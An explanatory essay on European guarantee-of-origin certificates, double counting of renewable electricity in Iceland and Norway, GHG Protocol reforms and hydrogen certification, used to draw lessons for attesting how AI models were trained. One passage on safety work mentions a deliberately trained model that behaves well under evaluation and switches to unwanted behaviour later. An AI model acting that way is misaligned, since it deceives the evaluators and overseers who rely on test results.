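# Lessons from guarantee-of-origin certification for attesting how AI models were trained

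## What does a guarantee of origin do, and why would an AI model need one?

A guarantee of origin (GO) is an electronic certificate recording that a particular plant produced one megawatt-hour of energy in a particular way. European countries issue about a billion of them a year, nearly all for electricity. GOs exist because some buyers care whether their electricity comes from a wind farm or a coal plant and will pay for the difference, but no instrument at the socket can show which it was. Someone else therefore has to inspect the production and record how the electricity was made.

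Buyers of AI models have a similar difficulty. A finished model is a very large file of numbers. Tests on the file can recover some of its history, but it shows little of the text it was trained on, the computing power its developer used or the safety work done along the way. Outsiders depend on the developer's word for most of this. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of an advocacy group on AI risk and a security startup, Aguirre and Millet (2024) wrote that developers in the summer of 2024 had no technical means of proving to another party how they had trained a model. They went on to build a prototype of one.

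### The life of one certificate

The legal basis of the GO is Article 19 of the EU Renewable Energy Directive of 2018. Member states must ensure that renewable energy producers receive GOs when they ask for them, though a state may refuse producers who already receive a subsidy. The standard GO covers one megawatt-hour (MWh), and no unit of energy may have more than one GO. A 2023 amendment allows smaller certificates, in multiples of one watt-hour, according to AIB's *RED III main changes for GOs* (2023). The issuing body, which creates GOs and keeps the registry, must be independent of anyone who produces, trades or supplies energy. It is usually a regulator or a grid operator.

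These organisations agree on common rules through the Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB) so that certificates can cross borders. The current rules for the European Energy Certificate System (EECS), AIB's *EECS Rules* (2026), took effect in May 2026. An invented example shows how they work.

To get GOs, the owner of a new wind farm in Norway registers it with Statnett, the Norwegian issuing body. She supplies its location, capacity, technology and start date, any public support it has received, and a diagram showing the position of every meter. Statnett must verify this information but does not have to visit the site. AIB leaves inspections largely to the discretion of each issuing body, but says one is "likely to be appropriate" when the issuing body does not know the plant, the technology is new or complex, the fuel includes biomass, or nobody can check the application in another way. The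 owner must let inspectors in, without notice if they insist. Her registration normally lapses after five years unless she renews it.

Checking plants and their production data is probably the weakest part of the procedure. *Technical support for RES policy development and implementation* (Van Stein-Callenfels, Klimscheffskij et al., 2020), a project for the European Commission, lists fraud in production data and the audit of plants among the main challenges facing the guarantee-of-origin system.

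The meter readings come from the body that also measures output to charge for use of the grid, so the certificate is based on figures that somebody already has a financial reason to get right. Electricity that the farm's own equipment uses does not count. If the farm delivered 2,500.4 MWh net in March, Statnett creates 2,500 GOs in the owner's account by the end of April and carries the remaining 0.4 MWh forward until it can make up a whole certificate. Each GO has a unique number and records the energy source, the production period, any subsidy, and the farm's identity, location, capacity and start date. Nobody may change these data afterwards except to correct errors.

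A wind turbine can only make wind power, so here the registration and the meter together settle nearly everything. A power station that burns wood and coal is harder to certify, because its meter measures only the total. The operator has to declare the mass M of each fuel and its average calorific value C, meaning the heat in each unit of mass. The share of output that can earn GOs for wood is at most the wood's share of the heat:

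M₁C₁ / (M₁C₁ + … + MₙCₙ)

where fuel 1 is the wood. Suppose the station burned 100 tonnes of wood at 15 gigajoules per tonne and 100 tonnes of coal at 25. Wood supplied 1,500 of the 4,000 gigajoules, so the operator can obtain wood GOs for at most 37.5% of the net output. The wind farm's certificates rest on a meter and a fact about turbines. The power station's rest on a meter and the operator's account of what went into the furnace.

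In Norway, the owner sells her 2,500 GOs to a trader, who sells them to an electricity supplier in Germany. For each sale, the certificates move from one account to another in a registry database. When a sale crosses a border, the two national registries exchange messages through a hub that AIB operates. The electricity is not part of these sales, because customers used it as soon as it entered the Norwegian grid in March.

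The German supplier uses the GOs to make a claim by requesting their cancellation, which permanently retires them. The request names the beneficiary, the country and the period in which the beneficiary consumed the energy. Each GO can be cancelled only once. After the cancellation, the issuing body may provide a statement that the beneficiary can show to others but cannot sell. The supplier may count a GO towards energy that its customers consumed at any time before the cancellation, or towards a current consumption period of up to one calendar year, so a GO for wind power generated in March can cover electricity used during a windless week in November.

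Under Article 19, GOs are valid for 12 months after the energy is produced, and unused ones expire after 18 months at the latest. Countries then count the expired GOs in the residual mix, the mix of energy sources left for consumers without certificates.

Statnett can also correct mistakes. If it discovers that the March reading was too high, it can withdraw the surplus GOs from the owner's account. If she has already sold them, it can persuade another holder to give up the same number of certificates of the same type, and recover the cost. This works because one megawatt-hour of Norwegian wind power is interchangeable with another. It is hard to see how it would work for AI, because withdrawing one model's certificate does nothing for people who bought a different model on false information.

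### How large the system is

At the end of 2025, AIB had 41 members in 36 countries, all of them issuing bodies with a government mandate, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Moldova has since joined, according to AIB's *Newsletters* (2026). Poland and Malta are the only EU countries that have not joined. The common rules bind only the issuing bodies, while producers and traders are bound by national law and their contracts with their own country's issuing body. AIB relies partly on its members to review one another. In 2025 it conducted 22 audits of issuing bodies and their registries, of which 14 were member reviews and 8 were technical audits. Each issuing body remains responsible for checking the power plants.

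Members issued electricity GOs for 1,091 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 1.09 billion certificates of the standard size. Holders cancelled GOs for 978 terawatt-hours, 90% of the amount issued that year. The share was 79% in 2021, so a long-standing surplus of unused certificates is shrinking. Germany cancelled the most, 224 terawatt-hours, and imported most of those certificates. Norway was the largest net exporter.

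Hydropower accounted for 424 terawatt-hours of the certificates, wind for 271, solar for 131 and hard coal for 8. Nuclear plants received 126, close to four times their 2021 figure. A GO records only where energy came from, and a country may issue GOs for any source. The European Commission's *Technical assistance to monitor functioning of the guarantees of origin (GO) system* (2025) points out that, for renewable energy, the directive's recitals give GOs the "sole function" of showing a final customer that a given quantity came from renewable sources. GOs do not count towards a country's renewable energy target.

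Coverage is also incomplete. AIB calculated that certificates and other recognised tracking systems accounted for 49% of European electricity consumption in 2025, and the rest had no individual record of origin.

### Three ways to tie a claim to a product

The Norwegian GOs ended up in Germany while the electricity stayed in Norway. Other certification systems tie the claim more closely to the physical goods, and an example with gas shows the range of approaches. A biogas plant produces 30 MWh of renewable gas, a gas field produces 70 MWh of fossil gas, and a group of customers burns all 100 MWh.

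Under physical segregation, the renewable gas has its own pipe. Anyone who draws from that pipe burns gas from the biogas plant, and an inspector could follow the pipe from one end to the other.

Under mass balance, certified and uncertified material may mix, but the amount sold as certified may not exceed the certified amount that went in. For example, if 30 MWh of renewable gas enters a pipe that also carries other gas, no customer can know which molecules they receive. The seller may describe at most 30 MWh as renewable, and only in sales to customers on that pipe.

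Under book and claim, the certificate is sold separately from the physical product. The biogas plant sells its gas into the pipe as ordinary gas and sells 30 certificates to any buyer, perhaps a factory in another country that burns gas from a different network. The factory may then claim 30 MWh of renewable gas, while customers on the original pipe may not claim any, even though some of them are burning it.

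The total is 30 MWh in each case, but the cases differ in how far they allow the claim to be separated from the gas it describes. The greater the separation, the greater the need for a registry that everybody respects, because nothing physical would stop the customers on the first pipe from calling their gas renewable too.

Electricity GOs are a book-and-claim system. Keeping electricity from different sources separate is impractical on a shared grid, and the recitals to the directive allow a GO to be transferred "independently of the energy to which it relates". Some links to the physical energy remain. A supplier cannot cancel an electricity GO to describe gas, and EU countries may recognise GOs from outside the Union only under a formal agreement and only where energy flows between the two sides.

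### What goes into a model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists mainly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. A fairly short program combines the weights with the user's input to produce an output. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output.

Training gives the weights useful values. The developer's computers run a piece of text from the training data through the model, which predicts each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). They compare each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with more text for weeks or months, and the weights at the end are the model. The data have shaped all the weights, but no weight belongs to a particular document, so nobody can read a list of sources off the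 file.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It rises with the number of weights and the amount of text. Developers usually follow the main run with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Much of how a model responds, including its refusal to help with dangerous requests, comes from these later rounds.

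A training certificate is any certificate that states how a model was trained. Aguirre and Millet want auditors to have a provable way of discovering the data, computing resources and procedures behind a model. Among the procedures, safety work matters most to outsiders, so this section tests three kinds of claim, about data, computing resources and safety work.

The most familiar question about a model's training is which data the developer used. Authors and publishers want to know whether their work is in there, and a business that builds on a model wants to know whether it is inheriting a copyright dispute. Evaluators want to know whether the developer trained the model on the questions in a safety test, because the score would then mean little. Aguirre and Millet consider exhaustive knowledge of the training data essential for this reason.

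Regulators are the main audience for claims about how much compute the developer used. Compute is a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be and to how much energy its training used. Aguirre and Millet expect developers to under-report compute even without malice, because building a model involves much experimentation and many unplanned changes, and competition discourages developers from documenting all of it.

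Developers also do safety work, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests or searching it for dangerous abilities before release. Governments, business customers and the public would like to know that this work took place. They could test the finished model instead, but a model can behave well under evaluation and switch to unwanted behaviour later. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained one that did this. Aguirre and Millet use this case to argue that a good test result cannot replace knowing how the developer made the model.

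Some of these claims differ from energy certificates because a developer gains by leaving something out. (This is an inference from the GO rules, not a point that Aguirre and Millet make.) A wind farm's owner gains by overstating her output, and the GO procedure guards against that with a meter that caps the number of certificates and a registry that retires each one after use. Claims about safety work invite the same kind of exaggeration. But a developer who wants to avoid a regulator's attention gains by underreporting compute. Omissions also matter for a claim that the training data contained no pirated books, because one unrecorded batch that contained them would make it false. A meter on one power plant can't detect a second plant that the owner didn't report. That hardly matters for GOs, because she only forgoes the certificates, but it could matter a great deal for a certificate of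 compute or data.

### The comparison with a bill of materials

Aguirre and Millet borrow their approach from manufacturing and software, not from energy. A manufacturer's bill of materials lists a product's parts and materials, and software companies have adopted the idea to list a program's components. Several groups have proposed the same for AI, and in November 2023 the US Army asked for information about an AI bill of materials for one of its projects. The document would list a model's training data, procedures and costs. A cryptographic link would tie it to one exact set of weights, so any later change to the weights would be detectable.

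Aguirre and Millet argue that the analogy fails when someone tries to check the list. An auditor who has a program's source code can rebuild the program and compare the two versions. Repeating an AI model's training with the same data and code can produce different weights, because the process is not fully deterministic, and retraining a large model would be far too expensive anyway. Publishing the data and code therefore does not prove that the developer used them to train the model. Aguirre and Millet's solution is for a trusted system or a third party to record and certify every step during training.

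In this respect a model is closer to a megawatt-hour than to a program. Nobody can check a GO by repeating the generation, so the certificate is only as good as the record made at the time. The comparison is limited, because a GO is separated from its megawatt-hour on the day of issue, whereas a bill of materials stays with its product. An AI developer is probably more like the operator of the mixed station than the operator of a wind farm. A data centre can train a model on any text, just as the mixed station can burn wood or coal, and the finished weights do not come with a list of what went in. Unless somebody recorded the inputs during training, a certificate for the data would rest on the operator's own declaration.

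## How does the same renewable electricity get counted twice?

One megawatt-hour of wind power can support two claims even when the meter is accurate and the operator is honest. This double counting can happen in three ways. An issuing body can create two certificates for the same energy, a holder can use one certificate twice, or someone can claim the energy without a certificate.

A registry can prevent duplicate certificates and duplicate use. The issuing body can see whether it has already issued certificates for a plant's output in a given month. Another organisation may run a separate certificate scheme for the same plant, but the rules quoted in AIB's *Compliance Assessment of Landsnet* (2023) generally forbid issuing a GO for output that already has another kind of certificate, unless that certificate is first withdrawn or cancelled. Using one GO for two claims is harder still, because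 cancelling it for the first claim retires it permanently.

The registry has no hold over a claim made without a certificate. A factory that calls its electricity renewable on its website doesn't need to open an account, request a cancellation or tell the issuing body anything. The registry's software can refuse an improper transaction, but here there is no transaction to refuse. (A registry of training certificates would presumably have the same gap.)

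Electricity suppliers double count renewable energy when they describe their power using national production statistics, which still include energy whose guarantees of origin (GOs) were exported. Governments can correct this by giving suppliers different statistics. Claims by consumers, such as factories and data centres, have proved much harder to control.

### How the residual mix works

The corrected statistics are the residual mix. Seebach, Timpe and colleagues (2015), in *Reliable Disclosure in Europe*, set out a method for calculating it. For each energy source in a country, the first step is:

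domestic residual = generation − GOs exported − GOs cancelled + GOs imported

The second step compares the total with the electricity consumption not covered by cancelled GOs. The two rarely match because certificates and electricity cross borders separately. A common European pool therefore absorbs one country's surplus and fills another's shortfall.

Suppose a country generates 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year, 90 from renewable sources and 10 from gas, and uses all of it domestically. Its producers sell GOs for 70 TWh abroad, and nobody in the country cancels any. In the accounts, that leaves 20 TWh of renewable energy and 10 TWh of gas for consumers who used 100 TWh.

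The missing 70 TWh comes from the countries that bought the GOs. Suppliers there covered 70 TWh of their sales with imported certificates, so 70 TWh of those countries' own generation, much of it fossil or nuclear, is not assigned to any consumer and goes into the European pool. If 10% of the pool is renewable, our country receives 7 TWh of renewable energy and 63 TWh from other sources, which makes its residual mix 27% renewable.

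Local factories use 60 TWh of the country's electricity and have no GOs. Based on the residual mix, they could describe 16.2 TWh of it as renewable, but they claim all 60 TWh because the local grid is renewable. The foreign buyers claim another 70 TWh, so the claims total 130 TWh, while only 90 TWh was produced. At least 40 TWh is therefore claimed twice, even though every certificate in the registry is valid.

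The residual mix can look absurd to the people who receive it. In 2021, Iceland generated 99.99% of its electricity from renewable sources, but the mix that its regulator published for suppliers to declare was 63% fossil, 24% nuclear and 13% renewable, even though Iceland has no nuclear power stations. The gap grew as Iceland exported more GOs. RE-DISS II (2015) put the renewable share of Iceland's residual mix at 88.7% in 2011 and 45% in 2014. An Icelandic factory manager might understandably ignore such a statement, but the system prevents double counting only if consumers use the declared mix.

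It also depends on certificates being the only way to track renewable energy. If a supplier and a customer agree privately that the customer is buying hydropower, nobody subtracts that hydropower from the residual mix. Seebach and colleagues concluded that the residual mix could not remove all double counting while such private tracking continued. They recommended making GOs the only tracking mechanism, with some exceptions for other centrally monitored schemes.

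### How much double counting there was in Europe

Seebach and colleagues reported on RE-DISS, a project that the European Commission supported to help countries produce compatible residual mixes. They also estimated how much difference better rules had made, and their work is still the main attempt to measure double counting across Europe.

Seebach and colleagues asked officials in 31 countries how suppliers there described electricity that had no certificate, and looked for five faults. The simplest was using production statistics without subtracting the electricity covered by GOs. Others included opaque tracking through contracts and a residual mix not coordinated with the rest of Europe. The researchers then recalculated each country's mix with its faults left in and compared it with the mix from the project's recommended method. They did this for the rules in force in 2010, 2012 and 2015,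 using 2014 energy data each time so that only the rules changed.

The simulation gave nearly 170 TWh a year of double-counted renewable energy under the 2010 rules, 76 TWh under the 2012 rules and 40 TWh under the 2015 rules. Certificates tracked close to 700 TWh of renewable generation in 2014, so 40 TWh is equivalent to about 6% of that total.

When renewable electricity is counted twice, some other electricity has to be missing from the sources listed on consumers' bills. Under the 2010 rules, suppliers' statements left out 120 TWh of nuclear power and 142 TWh of fossil power. By 2015, these omissions had fallen to 33 and 21 TWh, respectively. Another 85 TWh was listed as "unknown origin" in Norway, where customers probably assumed it was hydropower, but that category had disappeared by 2015.

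Seebach and colleagues call their values indicative, because national practice varies in ways that a central calculation can't capture. The 170 TWh is an estimate of what would have happened in 2014 if nobody had changed the rules, not a measurement of what happened in 2010. The people who ran the project also assessed its results, though they acknowledged that not every improvement was due to the project. The most important limit is that the simulation covers only faults in national mixes. It leaves out errors inside a supplier's own portfolio and claims that factories make on their websites, so the simulated error could fall to zero while the factories in the worked example went on claiming their 60 TWh.

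A newer figure for the whole of Europe is hard to find. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute that worked on the 2025 study for the European Commission, says the study found that GOs fulfil their core function, including preventing double counting. That is a fair verdict on the certificates, but events in Iceland and Norway make it hard to apply to everyone who claims renewable electricity.

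### Iceland

Iceland makes its electricity from hydropower and geothermal heat, which it used for decades to attract heavy industry. A 1995 brochure from its energy marketing unit promised power-intensive companies cheap, clean electricity that would "do wonders for their own corporate environmental image". Three aluminium smelters now use about 12 TWh a year, more than half of the electricity the country produces, according to journalist Hanno Böck's *The Trouble with European Green Electricity Certificates* in Industry Decarbonization.

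The first dispute concerned suppliers. In August 2012 the energy regulator in Flanders stopped accepting Icelandic GOs because Iceland's residual mix included renewable energy whose GOs had been exported. Iceland changed its law within weeks. From November, its suppliers had to prove the origin of their electricity with GOs or use a corrected residual mix, and Flanders accepted Icelandic GOs again. A regulator could solve this problem because the double counting occurred in an official calculation.

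The smelters' claims were another matter. In 2021 Iceland produced 19.6 TWh. It exported GOs for 14.8 TWh and cancelled GOs for 3.6 TWh at home. Smelters and data centres used roughly 13.7 TWh, and all those that AIB looked into advertised 100% renewable energy. Even if every GO cancelled in Iceland had been for them, about 10 TWh of their consumption would have had no certificate behind it. Added together, the exported GOs and the companies' consumption come to 28.5 TWh, almost one and a half times what the country produced. (The consumption figure is an estimate from 2019 shares, and some of the exported GOs were for 2020 production, but neither is likely to close a gap of that size.)

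Alcoa's smelter shows why the companies did not think they were doing anything wrong. Under a 40-year contract signed in 2003, Iceland's largest electricity company, state-owned Landsvirkjun, built a hydropower station to serve the smelter. In 2020 the station generated 4.87 TWh and the smelter used 4.85 TWh. Alcoa told Böck that it did not use GOs and that it reported the average mix of the local grid. The company had come to Iceland for hydropower and learned years later that, on paper, it was no longer getting any.

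But German and Flemish registries received GOs for 1.87 TWh of the station's 2021 output. Even if the station had run at full power all year, it would have had at most 1.4 TWh left after supplying the smelter. So if the smelter's power came from that station, at least some of the same output supported both Alcoa's claim and a foreign customer's.

Böck published an article about the problem in November 2022, and in January 2023 AIB's board appointed a panel to investigate Landsnet, Iceland's grid operator and issuing body. Landsnet told the panel that it could not control what consumers said. The energy regulator never met the panel, which could not force it to. Until that year Landsvirkjun had also owned nearly 65% of Landsnet, even though an issuing body is meant to be independent of producers.

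AIB's rules did not obviously cover the case. They prohibit GOs for energy whose origin somebody has already disclosed by another route, but "disclosure" means information that a supplier gives to a customer and does not include the customer's own public claims. The panel accepted this but argued that there had been disclosure anyway. It reasoned that each smelter was such a large part of its suppliers' business that the suppliers must have known about the renewable claims, so the supply agreements amounted to a form of disclosure. The panel also thought that Landsnet should have noticed the problem years earlier and, at a minimum, stopped issuing GOs to the producer concerned and referred the matter to the regulator.

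This reasoning was somewhat speculative, since the panel had not seen the supply agreements and inferred their meaning from the size of the customers. But the alternative was to accept that a German buyer had paid for an attribute that an Icelandic company was also using to sell aluminium. The panel pointed out that whoever owns a GO legally owns the attribute, so nobody in Iceland could still claim it after the export. It recommended suspending exports.

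AIB's board agreed on 27 April 2023 and ordered Landsnet to bring its system into line with the rules. AIB (2023) explained that the suspension only stopped GOs from being sent to other countries through AIB's hub. Landsnet could still issue GOs, and holders could still trade them inside Iceland and cancel them. AIB also stressed that it was not a public authority and could not decide whether any country should recognise Icelandic GOs. Germany's environment agency, which makes that decision for the largest market, stopped accepting them shortly afterwards.

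Landsvirkjun objected in *AIB suspends all exports of Icelandic GOs* that a seller of electricity cannot stop its customers from claiming to use renewable energy when they haven't bought GOs. The company called such claims illegal and misleading advertising, and blamed the government for failing to act. Icelandic energy companies were earning tens of millions of euros a year from GOs and hoped to earn hundreds of millions.

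The company had a point, because a producer can't easily control what its customers claim in their brochures. But Böck found that Landsvirkjun's own marketing praised Icelandic aluminium for its low carbon footprint, which it attributed mainly to renewable energy. AIB's panel had proposed a more modest remedy that a producer could comply with. Anyone requesting GOs would have to promise in their contract that nobody had used the same energy for the same purpose under another tracking method.

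The suspension lasted about five weeks. On 1 June, AIB's board decided to let exports resume the next day, provided that Landsnet reported within four months on the problems and what it had done about them. Landsvirkjun's *AIB board lifts suspension of exports of Icelandic GOs* called the decision fair and maintained that the company's sales had followed the rules. An Icelandic delegation that included the environment minister travelled to Germany in June. In late July, the German agency also accepted Icelandic GOs again, having concluded that there was no double counting in their provision.

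*Assessing Iceland's Guarantees of Origin* (2023), a report by Iceland's regulator, the National Energy Authority, confirmed that many of the power-intensive users claimed renewable energy and that, as of 2022, none of them had enough GOs to back the claim. The regulator called this "double claiming" rather than "double counting", and found that neither AIB's rules nor EU law prohibited it, since both deal with what suppliers tell consumers. The users were in breach of a 2012 Icelandic regulation that requires consumers to base statements about their electricity on what their supplier has disclosed, but the regulator had no power to enforce it against consumers.

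AIB's board closed the case in November 2023, shortly before the regulator published these findings. AIB's secretary general told Böck that Landsnet had met the requirements of the order and that the Icelandic authorities were pursuing the issue further in Iceland. Landsvirkjun welcomed the outcome but complained in *AIB permanently lifts ban on Icelandic Guarantees of Origin (GO) certificates* (2023) of "systemic governance deficiencies" in a market where a private association could do serious financial damage to a company.

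One smelter company changed the wording on its website. Böck reported that little else changed. In the first ten months of 2023, Iceland's net exports of guarantees of origin reached about 19 TWh, nearly a full year's production.

The regulator's distinction is a correct reading of the rules, but it doesn't help a German household that pays extra for Icelandic hydropower, because it makes no difference to the household whether the second claimant had a certificate. The main lesson is about jurisdiction. AIB had authority over Landsnet, Landsnet dealt with producers and traders, and the regulator supervised suppliers, but none of them had authority over the smelters making the claims.

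### Norway

Iceland is a small part of this market. Norway, the largest exporter, had net GO exports of about 87 TWh in 2022, and its factories also describe their electricity as renewable based on the local grid. Industry Decarbonization lists three analyses that found double claiming there, by a consultancy for the Norwegian energy ministry (2018), a law firm for an Austrian electricity company (2021) and a German energy research centre (2023). The German researchers found that Norway's five largest electricity users all advertised their electricity as renewable, and that together they used more than all the Norwegian renewable electricity whose GOs had stayed in the country.

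The law firm concluded that Germany should reject Norwegian GOs, but the German environment agency disagreed. AIB told Böck, "We are not assessing Norway regarding double counting," and did not say why. Böck notes that without Norway, many green electricity suppliers could not get enough certificates, at least in the near term. Whatever AIB's reason was, it is much easier to suspend a minor supplier from a certificate system than to suspend the biggest one.

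Industry Decarbonization's *Guarantees of Origin and Double Counting* quotes a March 2025 announcement by the Norwegian government that it had long worked to ensure that GOs would not prevent Norwegian businesses from reporting their electricity as renewable. The government's *Veileder for beregning av klimagassutslipp knyttet til strømbruk hos norske uttakskunder*, a guide to calculating emissions from electricity use, favours counting by the local grid. It argues that this gives better incentives to build renewable plants where people use the power. Counting this way may also help communities accept new plants if local industry benefits.

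Norwegian producers, meanwhile, continue to sell the GOs. The policy therefore benefits both halves of Norwegian industry at the expense of foreign buyers, who pay for an exclusive claim they do not get.

### Location-based and market-based accounting

Both sides can cite the same international standard. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol publishes the most widely used rules for companies' emissions reports, and its "scope 2" guidance covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heat and cooling a company buys. Since 2015, the guidance has required companies to report two figures (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates. The market-based figure uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, so a company that cancels GOs for all its consumption can report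 zero wherever it operates.

Either method would count all renewable electricity exactly once if everybody used it. In the worked example, the market-based method assigns 70 TWh of renewable electricity to the foreign buyers and 20 TWh to local consumers. The location-based method assigns nothing to the foreign buyers and 90% of the 100 TWh that local consumers use to those consumers. Both totals are 90 TWh, the amount of renewable electricity the country produced. The total reaches 130 TWh only when the foreign buyers use the market-based method and the factories use the location-based method.

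The same renewable electricity can be counted twice because companies have to calculate their emissions from electricity both by location and by certificates, but tend to advertise the lower figure. A smelter in Iceland gets its lower figure from its location, while a factory in Germany gets it from the certificates it buys. Government rules also accept both methods. A Norwegian company that receives state aid for the indirect cost of carbon prices must show that 30% of its energy is renewable, and it can do so by location. A German company with a subsidy for low-emission production must use renewable electricity and can meet this requirement with GOs, possibly Norwegian ones, so two governments may be rewarding the use of the same megawatt-hour.

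Location-based accounting stays close to the physical facts and rewards a company for building its factory where the grid is clean, but it gives a company on a dirty grid no credit for paying for clean power. Market-based accounting gives that credit, and its supporters hope these payments will finance new renewable plants, but there is little evidence that they do. The study that the Öko-Institut summarised found that GOs contribute very little to the expansion of renewable energy. The European Commission wrote in its March 2025 plan for the steel and metals industry that market-based instruments could let metal producers appear low-carbon while still relying on high-emission energy.

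### The revision of the GHG Protocol

GHG Protocol staff raise similar concerns in the *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update*. They point out that a company using electricity at night cannot plausibly be using daytime solar power from another, unconnected region, but the current rules let it report as if it were. Companies can also report zero emissions using certificates that may have done nothing to clean up the grid.

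A consultation that ran from October 2025 to January 2026 proposed two main changes to the market-based method. Large companies would have to match their certificates to their consumption by hour instead of by year, as most do now. The certified electricity would also have to be deliverable, meaning it could plausibly have reached the place where the company used it. Smaller companies would be exempt from hourly matching, and another clause would protect existing long-term contracts.

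The nearly 1,100 responses showed little support for either proposal. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, 22% of respondents strongly favoured hourly matching, but only 12% of businesses did. Opponents worried about cost and audits, and that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all. Many also argued that the market-based method is meant to record what a company buys, so no physical connection is necessary. Supporters answered that demand for certificates will not finance new plants unless the certificates match electricity use in time and place. Some also wanted to allow claims only from newer projects.

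In July 2026 the protocol's standards board asked its technical working group to develop several alternative approaches to market-based reporting. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a second consultation would follow later in the year and the finished standard in 2027. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets rules for companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now but will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, November 2026).

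Deliverability would matter most for Iceland. No cable connects the island to the rest of Europe, so a German company probably could no longer use Icelandic GOs in its market-based figure. This is an inference from the proposal, and the published summary does not suggest that it was written with Iceland in mind. Norway has cables to its neighbours, so the effect there would depend on how strictly the final text defined deliverability.

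Another proposal would require companies that have no certificates and no residual mix to use to assume that their electricity came from fossil fuels. At present, they may base their market-based figure on the grid average, which can include renewable energy that somebody else has bought. The proposal drew more support than hourly matching did, and it would close one route to double counting within the market-based method. But the consultation draft kept the requirement to report both market-based and location-based figures. A smelter beside a hydropower station could still truthfully publish its location-based figure, and comply with the standard, after its supplier had sold the GOs to somebody else.

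## How is hydrogen certified when clean and dirty hydrogen are identical?

A GO can be genuine and support only one claim, yet still give a false impression of emissions, as can happen with hydrogen. Most of the world's hydrogen comes from natural gas, in a process that releases roughly 10 kg of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilogram of hydrogen. An electrolyser, a machine that splits water with electricity, releases no CO2 itself. The hydrogen is the same either way, so a fertiliser factory can't test a delivery to find out how the seller made it.

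An electrolyser needs about 55 kWh of electricity to make a kilogram of hydrogen. On a grid that emits 400 g of CO2 per kWh, this causes 22 kg of emissions, about twice as much as making hydrogen from gas. The operator could buy GOs from a dam built decades ago and call the hydrogen renewable. But the dam would have generated the same electricity anyway. The electrolyser's large new demand raises emissions even though the GOs are valid, because other power stations, often burning gas or coal, have to generate more to meet it.

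This would matter less if buying GOs led to new renewable plants, but the study summarised by the Öko-Institut found that it rarely does. One reason is that existing plants, especially hydropower, have produced more certificates than buyers wanted, so sellers could supply a new buyer without anyone building a plant. As the surplus shrinks, very large purchases by hydrogen producers might raise the price enough to encourage construction.

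Some indirect evidence also suggests that income from GOs is not enough to finance new plants. *How to become RFNBO-certified* (Neeft and Bolsman, 2025), a guide from the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, says that only a limited number of megawatt-size renewable plants in the Netherlands were built without a subsidy. *Towards a Hydrogen Policy Reset in the EU* (2026), from the European gas industry association Eurogas, says that most new renewable projects rely on public support. Neither source measures the effect of GOs, but if the income from them were enough, one would expect to see more plants built without subsidies.

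### The EU's conditions for renewable electricity

EU law puts renewable hydrogen in a category called renewable fuels of non-biological origin (RFNBOs). Member states have targets for using RFNBOs in industry and transport. Hydrogen counts towards these targets only if the producer can show that the electricity meets conditions on its source, that the hydrogen cuts emissions by at least 70%, and that its records stay linked to the physical product as it changes hands. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity that fails one of these tests is still an RFNBO by definition, but it doesn't count towards the targets.

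The simplest way to meet the electricity conditions is to connect the electrolyser directly to a wind or solar farm. The farm must have started operating no more than 36 months before the electrolyser, but it may have received subsidies. Because the farm supplies the electrolyser directly, nobody needs to compare when and where the electricity is generated with when and where it is used.

Most electrolysers also need power from the grid. For that power, the operator usually has to sign a power purchase agreement, a contract with a named renewable plant. The operator must then meet conditions on additionality, time and place.

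Additionality requires the electricity to come from new capacity. The renewable plant must be no more than 36 months older than the electrolyser and must not have received operating or investment aid. Support for land or grid connections doesn't count as aid, nor does a subsidy the owner has fully repaid. Neeft and Bolsman explain that the rule is meant to avoid taking renewable power from existing consumers, who would then have to use fossil fuels instead.

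Temporal matching means that the renewable plant must generate the electricity in the same period in which the electrolyser uses it. That period is a calendar month until the end of 2029 and an hour from 2030. The operator may use a battery to move electricity from one period to another, as long as the battery is new and is on the site of the renewable plant or the electrolyser.

The two plants must also be in the same bidding zone, an area with a single wholesale electricity price. The Netherlands is one zone, so any Dutch wind farm meets this condition. A wind farm in a connected zone counts only in hours when electricity there costs at least as much as it does where the electrolyser is. If electricity were cheaper near the wind farm, the cables between the zones would probably be full and unable to carry the extra wind power.

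Several exceptions apply where extra demand is unlikely to cause many emissions:

- In a zone where more than 90% of electricity was renewable in a previous year, the operator doesn't need a contract with a particular plant, though there is a cap on the hours that qualify.
- If the grid emits less than 18 g of CO2 per megajoule, about 65 g per kWh, the operator can ignore additionality but must still match time and place.
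- Electricity also meets the time condition in any hour when the wholesale price is below €20 per MWh, or below 0.36 times the price of an EU permit to emit a tonne of CO2. Fossil plants can rarely make money at such prices.
- Electricity qualifies if using it spares the grid operator from having to turn down renewable plants.

A transitional rule creates a much larger loophole. Electrolysers that start operating before 2028 are exempt from additionality until the end of 2037. Such a plant could therefore use power from the old dam in the opening example for about a decade, if it had a contract for that power and met the conditions on time and place. The exemption doesn't cover hourly matching, which will apply to all electrolysers.

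### How the 70% saving is calculated

The emissions test compares the hydrogen with a fossil fuel that emits 94 g of CO2 equivalent per megajoule (MJ) of energy. If E is the hydrogen's own figure, the saving is:

(94 − E) / 94

Reaching 70% requires E to be at most 28.2 g/MJ. A kilogram of hydrogen contains about 120 MJ, so the limit is about 3.4 kg of CO2 per kilogram. The electrolyser in the opening example emitted 22 kg per kilogram, or 183 g/MJ, nearly twice as much as the fossil fuel.

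The figure covers everything from the supply of inputs to the use of the fuel:

E = inputs + processing + transport and distribution + use − carbon captured and stored

Electricity that meets the EU's conditions counts as having zero emissions. Other grid electricity counts at the grid's average emissions, so a producer can use a little of it and still pass the test.

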